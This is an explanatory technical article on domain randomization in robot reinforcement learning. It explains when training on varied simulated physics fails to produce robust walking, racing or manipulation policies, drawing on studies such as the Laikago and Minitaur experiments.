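# Where training diversity fails to produce robustness or correct generalization

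## What training diversity is meant to do, and what it depends on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, with a numerical reward as its only measure of success. Programs trained in a single environment tend to learn behaviour that works only there. Engineers usually address this by training the program on thousands of different environments, so that behaviour that relies on the quirks of one environment won't be rewarded for long. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as behaviour that carries over to situations absent from training. Training on varied environments often achieves this, but sometimes it fails.

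### A walking robot and its levels

An engineer who wants a two-legged robot to learn to walk can train a simulated copy, because simulated falls break nothing and a computer can run years of practice in hours. Many times a second, the robot's controller receives the joint angles, the joint speeds and the tilt of the body, and sends a command to each motor. The rule that maps these observations to commands is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. The simulator gives a small reward for every moment of forward progress and stops giving rewards after a fall. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, or episode (most researchers count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones). Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return.

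Suppose the simulator now redraws the robot's mass and the floor's friction at the start of every episode. Each combination of values, such as 42 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.6, defines a level, which is one fully specified environment from a family. The training distribution sets the probability of each level, and its support is the set of levels that can occur. If the mass ranges from 30 to 50 kilograms, a 60-kilogram robot is outside the support, however many episodes the training runs for.

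*Loco-Loco-RL* (2026), a paper on low-cost humanoid walking, varies joint friction, the masses of the robot's parts and the torque its motors can deliver. It varies joint properties by up to 50 per cent either way from their starting values, in place of a separate effort to model the motors accurately.

### Why engineers randomize a simulator

Roboticists randomize simulators during training because simulators are inaccurate. The difference between how a simulator and the real system behave is called the reality gap. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) attributes it to omitted physics, badly estimated parameters and the rounding of continuous motion into discrete time steps. The loss of performance on the real machine is what ultimately matters. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this loss from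 the reality gap and points out that a policy can transfer well from a simulator that remains inaccurate.

One way to deal with the gap is to shrink it. In system identification, engineers measure the real system and set the simulator to match. For example, they weigh the robot, drag a foot across the floor, and record how the motors respond to known commands. The work is slow and error-prone, and tuning cannot add physics that the simulator lacks, such as play in the gears or a leg that bends under load.

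Domain randomization instead leaves the simulator inaccurate and trains one policy on levels drawn from a fixed distribution over the simulator's parameters, in the hope that a policy able to handle all of them can also handle reality. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by first reducing the gap between simulation and reality as far as possible, then training the policy to tolerate what is left.

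The idea predates deep learning. Muratore and colleagues trace it to Nick Jakobi. In 1995, he and his co-workers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors, and were arguably the first to transfer a learned controller from simulation to a real robot. Two years later, Jakobi conjectured that controllers that evolve to be reliably fit in simulation will transfer no matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. This is a very strong claim, and several of the failures below bear on it.

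The modern name owes its currency to a paper about images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate objects on a table, using only crudely rendered pictures with random textures, lights, camera positions and clutter. With enough variety, they reasoned, the real world might look to the network like "just another variation". On 480 real webcam images the network placed objects to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. Its error on the simulated pictures was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so the variety had bridged the gap without closing it. (There was no reinforcement learning here; the network only had to see.)

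*Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to physics instead of appearance. The task was to push a puck to a target with a robot arm. At the start of each training episode, the simulator randomized 95 dynamics parameters, some over wide ranges. For example, the mass of each link of the arm could vary from a quarter of its default to four times the default. The researchers then ran the policy on the real arm without further training, a test called zero-shot transfer, and it succeeded in 89 per cent of 28 trials. A policy trained without randomization failed in all ten of its trials.

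That contrast somewhat overstates the effect of randomization, since the successful policy also had a memory of past observations and the failed one had none. Between two memoryless policies, randomization raised real-world success from zero to 67 per cent, still a large effect, though measured in only a dozen trials. Peng and colleagues also held single parameters fixed during training. Fixing the masses of the arm's links lowered success to 64 per cent, fixing the delay between actions lowered it to 29 per cent, and leaving out sensor noise lowered it to 25 per cent. These samples are also small, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from a few particular kinds of variation rather than from variety as such.

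By 2026 the method had become ordinary; *SHOES* (2026), a paper on legged robots, calls it a standard recipe.

Domain randomization draws levels from a fixed distribution, which stays the same whether the robot falls at the first step or has walked without trouble for a week. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed replacing this distribution with an automatic teacher. The designer supplies only the free parameters (mass, friction, the position of obstacles), and the teacher chooses their settings based on how the learner is doing. They named this approach unsupervised environment design (UED). Domain randomization is the limiting case in which the teacher rates every level the same, so *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) classes it as the most naive form of UED.

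### Three ways to rank policies over many levels

When there are many levels, "the best policy" is ambiguous, because one policy may do better than another on some levels and worse on others. V(π, θ) denotes the expected return of policy π on level θ. Three objectives recur in this literature.

- The highest average return: choose π to maximize the mean of V(π, θ), with θ drawn from the fixed training distribution. Domain randomization pursues this one.
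- The best worst-case return: choose π to maximize the minimum of V(π, θ) over all levels θ in the support.
- The smallest worst-case regret. The regret of π on θ is max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ), where the maximum runs over all policies π′; in words, the best return anyone could get on that level minus the return that π gets. Choose π to minimize the largest regret over all levels in the support.

Dennis and colleagues found all three in an older theory of decisions under ignorance, where they are named after Laplace, Wald and Savage. Invented numbers for the walking robot illustrate how they differ. The robot has two possible policies, a brisk one that takes long strides and a careful one that shuffles.

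| Level | Best achievable return | Brisk policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load, dry floor | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Heavy load, dry floor | 90 | 60 | 86 |
| Normal load, almost no friction | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Average, levels equally likely | | 50 | 52 |
| Worst return | | 0 | 10 |
| Largest regret | | 30 | 40 |

If the levels are equally likely, the careful policy has the higher average return (52 against 50) and the higher worst-case return (10 against 0). But the brisk policy has the lower maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best achievable return on a level. The brisk policy's regret on the three levels is 10, 30 and 10, and the careful policy's is 40, 4 and 0.

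The average is also the only one of the three that depends on how often each level comes up. If the normal load on a dry floor makes up half the episodes and the other two levels a quarter each, the brisk policy averages 60 and the careful one 54. The winner changes to the brisk policy, even though both policies behave as before. The worst return and the largest regret don't change, since they depend only on which levels are in the support. Engineers who maximize average return are therefore relying on probabilities that they have often guessed.

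Averages can also hide outright failure. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, while each of five rivals earns 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. The rivals average 80 when the levels are equally likely, so the average favours a policy that fails somewhere over one that never does. Whatever the probabilities, at least one rival still averages 80 or more.

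Worst-case return has the opposite problem. In the table, the nearly frictionless floor alone determines the worst case, although even a perfect policy earns only 10 there, and the 30 points at stake on the dry floor are ignored. If the floor were impossible, every policy would score zero in the worst case and the objective could not rank them. Regret avoids this because every policy has zero regret on a level where the best achievable return is zero. But calculating regret requires the best achievable return, shown in the table's first column of numbers, and real projects seldom know it. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) notes that computing regret is intractable for many complex tasks. Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by training a second agent on the same levels and taking the difference between the two agents' returns.

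The objectives also don't always have the effects their names suggest. *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization for Contact-Rich Sampling-based Predictive Control* (2026) reports a simulated experiment in which a planner, not a learned policy, had to push a block into place. The planner rated each candidate plan by its average, worst or best result over a set of randomized simulators. Rating plans by their worst result generally led to the worst performance, which declined further as the number of simulators grew. Rating them by their best result performed best or close to it. This is only one task, but it is a reason not to assume that training for the worst case makes a system safer in use.

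### Four conditions

Whichever objective a project adopts, varied training depends on four conditions to work. In each of the failures below, at least one of these conditions does not hold.

The deployment case has to resemble something the training distribution covers, though it need not be identical. When Peng and colleagues fixed a packet of chips to the underside of their puck, which made it slide differently, the arm still succeeded 91 per cent of the time. But the resemblance has to hold in the respects that matter, and engineers may learn only afterwards which those are. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid that had learned to walk with stiff ankles. This caused no trouble in simulation, but on real ground the robot stumbled whenever a foot landed at an unplanned angle. The engineers then added rough terrain to the training levels, which they could do because their simulator could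 represent it. When a simulator lacks the relevant physics altogether, the mismatch is structural, and widening the range of parameters will not fix it.

A single policy also has to do well across the whole training range. Suppose a light robot needs quick steps and a heavy one needs slow steps. A policy that cannot tell which robot it is controlling has to settle for a gait that is tolerable on both. Memory helps because the policy can infer the robot's mass from its response to the first few commands, which is probably why the policy with memory did best on the real arm in the puck experiment. But memory doesn't remove the problem. According to *FADA* (2026), a paper on humanoid control, broad randomization often yields an overly conservative policy, one that gives up speed or precision on the actual robot to stay safe across the range. The first two conditions therefore conflict, because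 widening the range makes it more likely to include reality but also makes it harder for a single policy to do well throughout.

The benefit of diversity also depends on what the sampled levels teach. A learner improves by comparing attempts that went better with attempts that went worse, so a level where every attempt ends the same way gives it nothing to compare. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels using a common score called learnability, which is p(1 − p) for a level the learner solves with probability p. The score peaks at 0.25 when the learner solves the level half the time, falls to about 0.01 at a success rate of 99 per cent, and is zero when the learner always succeeds or always fails. A robot that spends half its episodes on a frictionless floor, where it always fails, therefore gets only half the training that its episode count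 suggests.

Finally, the variation has to separate the intended goal from its proxies. A proxy goal is one that calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in nearly all training levels but not elsewhere. Suppose the robot earns its reward by reaching a charging dock, and the dock stands at the north end of the room in every level. "Walk to the dock" and "walk north" then earn exactly the same return. Varying mass and friction will not change this, because neither affects where the dock is. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) states formally that a level offers no training signal against the proxy if every best way of pursuing the proxy there is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. The result can be what the paper calls goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses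 them for the wrong goal. The robot might walk well at every weight and on every floor but still walk past a dock that someone had moved to the south wall.

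## A four-legged robot that did not need randomization and walked more slowly with it

By the end of the 2010s, many groups that trained legged robots in simulation randomized the physics almost by default. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) skipped that step in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, which used the Laikago, a dog-sized four-legged robot made by Unitree. An earlier team led by Xue Bin Peng, who also worked on the puck experiment, had found that policies for the same model of robot failed when run directly on the hardware and needed further adaptation there. The new policies made the real robot walk, trot and pace without randomization or adaptation.

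Xie and colleagues also built policies that failed on the robot whether or not they randomized the physics. They concluded that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings. One success without randomization and one failure with it are enough to support that conclusion, but they don't show how often engineers can do without randomization.

### Training on one fixed set of physics

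The researchers wrote a crude reference motion for each gait, so the policy did not have to learn one from scratch. In these motions, sine waves lift the feet in the right order while the body moves at constant speed. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs swing together; in a pace, legs on the same side swing together; in a walk, each leg moves in turn. Forty times a second, the policy received the robot's orientation, joint angles and velocities, along with the phase of the gait and the desired speed. It output a residual, a small correction to the reference angle of each of the twelve joints. The reward measured how closely the robot kept to the reference.

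A simple controller at each joint then turned the corrected angle into a motor torque:

torque = k_p × (target angle − actual angle) − k_d × joint speed

This behaves like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, with a damper that slows the joint down. Xie and colleagues set the spring's stiffness, called the proportional gain k_p, to 40 newton-metres per radian and the damping gain k_d to 0.5.

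Xie and colleagues trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator ran 1,600 copies of the robot at once, and training one policy took six to eight hours on a single graphics card. Every copy had the same mass, motors and delays. Training still included some variety because the gaits had different speeds and stepping frequencies, and PPO explores by adding random noise to the policy's actions. They credit that noise with the robot's ability to turn and step sideways on command, which it was not explicitly trained to do.

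### How much error the policies could absorb

Five tests measured how wrong the simulator could be before the robot fell. The researchers added weight to the body, weakened the joint springs (a stand-in for motor friction), delayed the control signals, pushed the robot sideways for five seconds, and sent it up and down slopes. A policy passed if the robot kept its balance for more than ten seconds, even if it ignored the commanded speed. The simulated figures below average three separately trained policies for each gait. The researchers tried only one policy per gait on the hardware, for fear of damaging the robot.

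| Limit reached | Trot, simulated | Trot, real | Pace, simulated | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest added load (kg) | 9 | 10 | 20 | 8 |
| Lowest joint gain (40 in training) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Longest added delay (ms) | 17 | 16 | 17 | 16 |
| Strongest sideways push (N) | 50 | not measured | 43 | not measured |
| Steepest uphill slope (degrees) | 11 | 4 | 13 | 4 |
| Steepest downhill slope (degrees) | 6 | 6 | 11 | 6 |

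For the trot, the simulated and real limits agree closely on load, gain and delay, but on uphill slopes the real robot managed barely a third of the simulated angle. With the pace, it carried less than half the load it could in simulation. So the simulator did not predict the robot's limits especially well. The policies worked anyway because they could tolerate much larger errors than they encountered. The manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5 per cent of the true value, and the delay in the real system was usually under 4 milliseconds.

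### Two designs that randomization could not rescue

Xie and colleagues noticed two design differences that might explain why the earlier Laikago policies had failed to transfer. The earlier policies received raw sensor readings without an estimate of the body's velocity, and their joint springs were far stiffer, with a gain of 220.

To test these explanations, the researchers trained pacing policies without velocity feedback and trotting policies with a gain of 160, avoiding 220 because it could make the robot unstable. They trained each design with and without randomization, with three policies per setting. Randomization varied mass by 20 per cent either way, inertia by 50 per cent, the joint gain by 20 units and the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds.

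All of these designs failed on the real robot. Without velocity feedback, the robot could not control its sideways drift and often fell sideways. Adding sideways pushes to the training did not help, because the policy had no good way to detect the drift it needed to correct. With stiff joints, the robot moved rigidly and sometimes kicked a foot backwards before it had landed, when that foot should already have been bearing weight.

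This is good evidence that design choices can make a transfer fail even with randomization. It is a less complete explanation of the earlier failure, because each change was tested on only one gait and nobody reran the original system.

### Why stiff joints widen the gap

Suppose the ground is slightly higher than expected, so the foot lands early and a joint stops 0.1 radians short of its simulated position. The motor torque is then off by 4 newton-metres with a gain of 40 and by 16 with a gain of 160, so the higher gain makes the leg push harder against the ground.

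The gain also changes what the policy's output controls. If a joint needs 12 newton-metres to hold up the body, a policy with soft springs has to place the target 0.3 radians beyond the joint's actual position. The joint never gets there, so the target effectively sets a force. With stiff springs the target is only 0.075 radians away, so it effectively sets a position, and the motor pushes the joint toward it even when the ground is in the way. Recordings from a hip joint fit this account. The joint lagged well behind its target at the soft setting and followed it closely at the stiff one.

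Two humanoid robots show the same pattern. *Torque-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task-and-Robot Agnostic Learning on Bipedal Robots* (2023) reports that TOCABI's joint controllers produced large torques on early contact, and that policies succeeded more often as the researchers repeatedly halved the gain. *ECO* (2026) traces instability at ground contact to stiff ankles that reacted to sensor noise, and reports that softening the ankles fixed the problem.

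Transfer can also suffer without contact. *Tune to Learn* (Bronars, Park and Agrawal, 2026) studied a robot arm reaching for points in the air, with the simulator fitted to the real arm separately for each combination of gains. When the joints were stiff and heavily damped, the fitting error was more than ten times smaller than at the other settings. Yet policies trained at those settings departed furthest from their simulated behaviour, mostly by shaking at high frequency, and varying the fitted parameters by 10 per cent during training did not stop the shaking. Bronars and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which the policy reacts to a small discrepancy, the stiff controller turns that reaction into a large torque, and the arm ends up in a state it never visited in simulation. If they are right, tuning the joints until the simulator matches the robot may make transfer worse.

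Softer gains are not always better. Bellegarda and Nguyen (2021), in *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a running robot at several gains and tested the policies in a second simulator. With damping held at 0.5, the robot succeeded in none of ten trials at a gain of 20, nine at 50, and four at 70. Heavier robots also have a narrower range of workable gains. According to Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, doubling a robot's size requires joints sixteen times as stiff, while the available torque grows only eightfold. Several of them work at Apptronik, which builds large humanoids, and they report that gains low enough to make learning easy transfer poorly on such machines.

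### What randomization cost, and where it paid

Xie and colleagues also tried randomization on the design that had already transferred successfully without it. With randomization, the trotting policy reached a top speed of 0.9 metres per second, compared with 1.1 without it, both in simulation and on the real robot.

The two faulty designs show in more detail what randomization changed. These limits come from simulation and are averaged over three policies, with the standard deviation given where it was large.

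| Policy | Load (kg) | Delay (ms) | Push (N) | Uphill (degrees) | Downhill (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace without velocity feedback | 18 | 12 | 22 | 4 | 7 |
| The same, randomized | 9 ± 4 | 38 | 13 ± 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Trot with stiff joints | 18 ± 12 | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | 10 | 5 ± 3 |
| The same, randomized | 8 | 41 | 12 ± 8 | 12 | 1 |

Randomization greatly increased tolerance of delay, to about 40 milliseconds. But the real robot's delay was under 4 milliseconds, and even the weakest unrandomized policy in the table tolerated 12, so the extra tolerance was useless on this robot. It also came with a lower tolerance of pushes and loads, which robots encounter in use.

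With three policies per setting, the fall in push tolerance for the stiff trot, from 18 to 12 newtons, is well within the noise; the fall from 22 to 13 for the pace is more convincing. Load capacity also fell. Mass was one of the randomized parameters, but it varied by only 20 per cent either way, and the test loads were far heavier than that. Every policy in this table failed on the robot, and the loss of speed is the only drawback of randomization that the researchers measured in a policy that worked.

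Randomization did help with latency. Policies trained with no delay failed once the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. The researchers trained another policy in which only the delay varied, between 0 and 20 milliseconds, and it tolerated delays of up to 32 milliseconds, both in simulation and on the robot. This would have kept a robot with slow electronics from falling. They therefore recommend using tests in simulation to find the parameters to which a policy is sensitive, randomizing those where the simulator may be badly wrong, and leaving the rest alone.

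### The Minitaur, where randomization helped

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real*, had already trained such a machine, a small four-legged robot called the Minitaur. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024), a survey, counts this work among the first uses of domain randomization on legged robots. The onboard computer that ran the Minitaur's neural network had a fluctuating delay, typically 15 to 19 milliseconds. The Laikago policies trained without randomization began to fail at about that delay. The robots differ too much for a close comparison, but Xie and colleagues themselves name the Minitaur's latency as a case that calls for randomization.

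Tan and colleagues first improved the simulator by taking a Minitaur apart, weighing and measuring the pieces, modeling the motors more accurately and adding the measured delays. Then they randomized ten quantities, including mass, inertia, battery voltage, friction and latency, mostly within ranges based on measurements plus a small safety margin. They also used random pushes to knock the simulated robot off balance. The pushes had much the same effect as varying the ten quantities, so they reported the two together as randomization.

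To measure the reality gap, they compared each controller's return in simulation with its return on the robot. They trained 100 controllers for each condition, took the three with the highest simulated returns, and ran each three times on the Minitaur. Controllers trained in the original simulator did badly on the robot, even when training included random pushes. Those trained with pushes in the improved simulator did about as well on the robot as in simulation. The Minitaur results, like the Laikago results, therefore support the "not sufficient" half of the claim.

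They differ on whether randomization still helped once the simulator was good. On the Minitaur, it further narrowed the gap between simulation and reality. The best combination was randomization with a policy that received only four numbers (the body's tilt and rate of tilt in two directions). With it, the robot trotted more than three metres without falling in all nine runs.

Tan and colleagues tested controllers in many simulated environments, setting one parameter at a time to ten values across its range. Here too, randomized controllers had a lower average return, though their returns varied less. When the researchers varied the robot's inertia, for example, the unrandomized controller did better near the value it had trained on but could do much worse away from it. They concluded that engineers should randomize only when necessary, and Xie and colleagues made a similar recommendation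 two years later.

Tan and colleagues improved transfer on the Minitaur by removing information from the policy, which appears to conflict with the Laikago result, where removing velocity feedback ruined transfer. The extra readings in the Minitaur experiment were motor angles, which they believe gave the policy more ways to depend on details of the simulation. The Laikago's policy needed velocity feedback to stay upright. The Minitaur's legs also move only forwards and backwards, so its policy could not have used them to step against a sideways drift.

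### Which parameters matter

The Laikago evidence comes from one robot moving at about one metre per second, and Xie and colleagues expected the gap to be wider for running and jumping. Their policy also had no memory to help it identify the robot it was controlling, which made this an unfavourable setting for randomization.

At higher speeds the result can reverse. Bellegarda and Nguyen trained a robot to run at about four metres per second, then tested it in a second simulator. Without randomization it fell within two metres. It ran 5 metres when training varied only the ground friction, and 7 when training also added a random load. When training varied friction, load and the mass of each body part (mass by up to 20 per cent), it ran almost 80 metres in 20 seconds and did not fall in any of ten trials. With every smaller combination it fell every time. The tests did not include a real robot,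 but the result seems to conflict with the advice to randomize only what the simulator gets wrong, because the robot in the test carried no load and had exactly its nominal mass.

A possible explanation is that training with random forces may also prepare a policy for errors in physical parameters, since, as Tan and colleagues remark, such an error acts on the robot like an extra force. *HiLo* (2025) applies this idea to a humanoid, replacing most of the randomized parameters with random torques at the joints. Its engineers still had to randomize the delay separately, because random torques don't reproduce a late response.

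Other projects have had mixed results with randomization. The controller in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator* (2022) moved shakily on the real robot when trained without it, and its designers blamed small errors in leg length, motor position and centre of mass. In *Towards bridging the gap* (2025), Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter fitted the joint parameters of three quadrupeds to about 20 seconds of recorded motion and then trained without randomizing the robots' dynamics, though they still varied the pushes, ground friction and terrain. When they skipped the fitting as well, their ANYmal robot could not walk forwards and a crane had to catch it. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) used randomization from the start, but transfer remained difficult until the engineers added a learned model of the motors.

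Morgenstein and colleagues go further and write that careful measurement has replaced broad randomization in practice. That may be true of the large humanoids they work on, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2026 projects that still randomize heavily.

Many engineers now choose which parameters to randomize for a particular machine and task. *No More Blind Spots* (2025) singles out motor efficiency for a two-legged robot that has to climb half-metre steps, because its knee motor can run out of torque. *HuMBLE* randomized joint friction on the Atlas humanoid because its ankle linkage tends to stick. But the team could not always tell in advance what would matter, and added rough terrain for its other humanoid, the stiff-ankled Unitree G1, only after that robot had stumbled.

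## How the width of the randomized range changes what a policy learns

The Laikago trotted more slowly after randomized training, even though the randomized range covered the real robot's mass and delay. A much simpler robot, with only one decision to make, shows how this can happen.

The robot picks a single speed v without being able to observe the floor's friction coefficient. If v exceeds twice the coefficient, the robot falls; otherwise it stays up and earns a reward of v. On a floor with a known coefficient of 0.5, the best speed is 1.0.

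Now suppose that training draws the friction uniformly from a range, and that a fall costs c. Let a be twice the lowest friction in the range and b twice the highest. Speeds up to a are then safe on every floor, and speeds above b are safe on none. At a speed between a and b, the robot stays up with probability (b − v)/(b − a), so its average return is

[v(b − v) − c(v − a)] / (b − a)

The best speed is (b − c)/2 or a, whichever is larger.

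| Friction range | Cost of a fall | Best speed | Floors where it falls | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | none | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 | none | 0.80 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 44% | 0.51 |

Both ranges are centred on a friction of 0.5. If the real floor has that friction, a robot trained on the narrow range moves a fifth slower than it could. A robot trained on the wide range, with falls heavily penalized, moves three fifths slower. The slower speed helps only on slippery floors that the robot will never meet.

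When falls carry no penalty, a robot trained on the wide range instead runs at 0.9 and falls on every floor with friction below 0.45, because its reward on the other floors more than makes up for the falls. So a wide range can make a policy too cautious or too reckless, depending on a penalty that the engineer may have chosen for unrelated reasons.

Changing the objective doesn't remove the problem. Maximizing the worst-case return gives a speed of 0.2 on the wide range, which is safe everywhere but very slow. Minimizing the largest regret gives the same speeds as maximizing the average, 0.4 with a fall penalty of 1 and 0.9 with no penalty.

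### What it takes to sense the floor

A robot that could sense the friction would run at exactly twice the friction value, never fall, and average 1.0 on either range. The loss in this example comes from using one speed on every floor, not from the width of the range itself.

Memory can substitute for a friction sensor, and it probably helped in a similar way in the puck experiment. Suppose falls carry no penalty and the robot makes two runs on the same floor, the first at 0.9. If it stays up, it runs at 0.9 again. If it falls, the highest safe speed must be between 0.2 and 0.9, and the best speed for the second run is 0.45. Remembering the first run raises the average return of the second from 0.51 to 0.63 and cuts its chance of a fall from 44 to 16 per cent.

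The first run has to be fast enough to show which floor the robot is on, though. A robot that starts at a speed of 0.2 stays up on every floor in the range, so it can't tell them apart. When falls are heavily penalized, a policy may therefore move too slowly to learn that it could safely go faster. Real robots can usually learn about the floor with less risk, because a foot can slip a little without causing a fall.

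Memory can also help a policy that never works out which system it is controlling. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, give an example with a single number x that the controller has to bring to zero. At each step,

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t), where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

and u is the controller's action. Without control, x grows by 10 per cent a step in either system, and in the second its sign also flips each time. A memoryless linear controller sets u = k·x(t), which works only if a + k lies between −1 and 1. For a = 1.1, this requires a k between −2.1 and −0.1; for a = −1.1, it requires a k between 0.1 and 2.1. No value of k satisfies both.

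The controller u = −0.21·x(t−1), which uses only the previous value of x, stabilizes both systems. Over two steps the sign of a cancels, because 1.1 and −1.1 have the same square, so a correction based on the earlier value pushes x toward zero in both systems. Starting from 1, the size of x goes to 1.1, 1.0, 0.87 and 0.75 in both.

Fujinami and colleagues note that finding the best policy over arbitrary histories is generally intractable, and they prove that their own training method reaches the best controller only when the randomized systems are sufficiently alike. Roboticists often simplify the problem by training a teacher that receives the true friction and mass, then training a student to imitate it from sensor readings alone. Lee (2026) points out in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that exact imitation may be impossible if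 the teacher relies on information the student cannot infer from its history. The student then needs either another sensor or a response that is tolerable in every case.

### A racing car that slowed down

In *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025) measured how much a wider randomized range hurts racing performance. They trained policies to drive a one-eighth-scale car around an L-shaped track 17 metres long and one metre wide. At the start of each training episode, the simulator multiplied parameters of the car model by random factors centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. Only tyre friction varied for one set of policies, while all the car model's parameters varied for another, including mass, inertia and weight distribution.

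The researchers tested each policy over 20 laps, recording lap times and how far and how long the car strayed outside the track. As the range of friction in training widened, lap times tended to rise and the car strayed less. The policies became more cautious, as in the friction example, and somewhat safer.

They blame the policy's lack of memory. This is plausible, but they did not train a policy with memory to check it. The explanation also doesn't fully account for the other set of policies. Varying all the parameters led to slower laps than varying friction alone, and the car also strayed further from the track. If the policy had only become more cautious, it should have been slower but safer. Because it was worse in both respects, it had probably also learned the task less well.

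A policy trained with a small amount of randomization could still drive very fast. The researchers chose the policy trained with a friction spread of 0.02 for their later experiments, and it averaged 5.77 seconds a lap on the real car. A human expert who had come fifth in the Polish indoor championship averaged 5.94 seconds after two hours of practice.

### Covering the test conditions was not enough

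In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested whether a wider range helps when the test conditions lie far from the simulator's standard settings. They used 18 simulated control tasks, three learning algorithms and five levels of randomization. The lowest level had none. The narrow range varied mass by 15 per cent either way, the moderate range by 20 and the broad range by 30, while the extensive range ran from half the standard mass to 1.8 times it. These ranges also varied damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the body parts.

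The researchers then tested the policies on two fixed sets of 15 environments. One set stayed close to the standard settings. In the other, every parameter lay outside the narrow range but inside the broad and extensive ones.

In tests near the standard settings, narrow randomization often did better than none, but widening the range further could undo the gain. Although the broad and extensive ranges included the shifted test conditions, they did not consistently beat the narrow and moderate ranges. In a task where a simulated finger spins an object, training on the narrow range worked well even though that range included none of the test environments.

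Hamed and colleagues used only the best of several training runs for each setting in these transfer tests. This hides how often training failed, which matters if wider ranges make training less reliable. But the pattern also appears outside their benchmark. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports that, on the humanoid TOCABI, a policy trained with an intermediate range tracked forward speed better than policies trained with a narrower or wider one.

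One explanation, shown by the friction example, is that a policy can train on a range that includes the real floor and still learn a speed that is wrong for it. Hamed and colleagues add that a broader range makes the learning problem harder and leaves less experience for each part of the range. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists harder learning and more conservative policies as separate drawbacks of a wider range. More training can make up for limited experience, but it will not make the best single speed for the whole range any faster.

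### When the policy has simply not learned the task

When a robot trained over a wide randomized range doesn't complete its task, it is easy to mistake poor learning for caution. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to open a drawer for 200 rounds, randomizing the cabinet's side-to-side position. The arm learned the task when the position had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres. At larger standard deviations, up to 10 centimetres, it reached the handle but did not open the drawer. When the cabinet's position varied along all three axes, the arm did not even learn to reach the handle at standard deviations above 2 centimetres.

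Chebotar and colleagues call the policies that stopped at the handle conservative, but too little training or too small a network (two layers of 64 units) are likelier explanations. The arm's observations included the position of the drawer handle, so it did not need one compromise motion for every cabinet, or memory to find out where the cabinet was. A policy that opened the drawer across much of the range may well have existed. Partial credit may also have contributed, because most of the reward came from reaching the handle, so a policy could score fairly well without opening the drawer.

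The HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, provides stronger evidence that training failed to find a better policy. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues trained it while scaling its mass by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and its friction by a factor between 0.1 and 0.9. When tested over the same ranges, the resulting policy averaged a return of 3,864 across ten training runs, while a policy trained without randomization averaged 5,659. The same procedure helped two other simulated robots, more than doubling the return of a one-legged hopper.

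Domain randomization trains a policy to maximize average return over its range, but an ordinary policy with the same kind of inputs scored almost 50% higher on that range. The ordinary policy had trained only at the standard friction factor of 1.0, which lies outside the range. Randomized training therefore failed to find a better policy that was available, so a compromise between friction levels cannot explain its lower score.

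The randomized policy did well at low friction and badly elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suspected that the averaging objective had led the policy to favour one part of the range, as it does in the friction example when falls carry no penalty. But favouring low friction lowered the policy's average, whereas abandoning the slippery floors raises it in that example. When they moved the friction range to between 0.5 and 1.5, randomization became the most robust of the methods they compared. The new range was slightly wider than the old one, so width alone did not explain the earlier failure, and they concluded that optimization difficulties were partly responsible.

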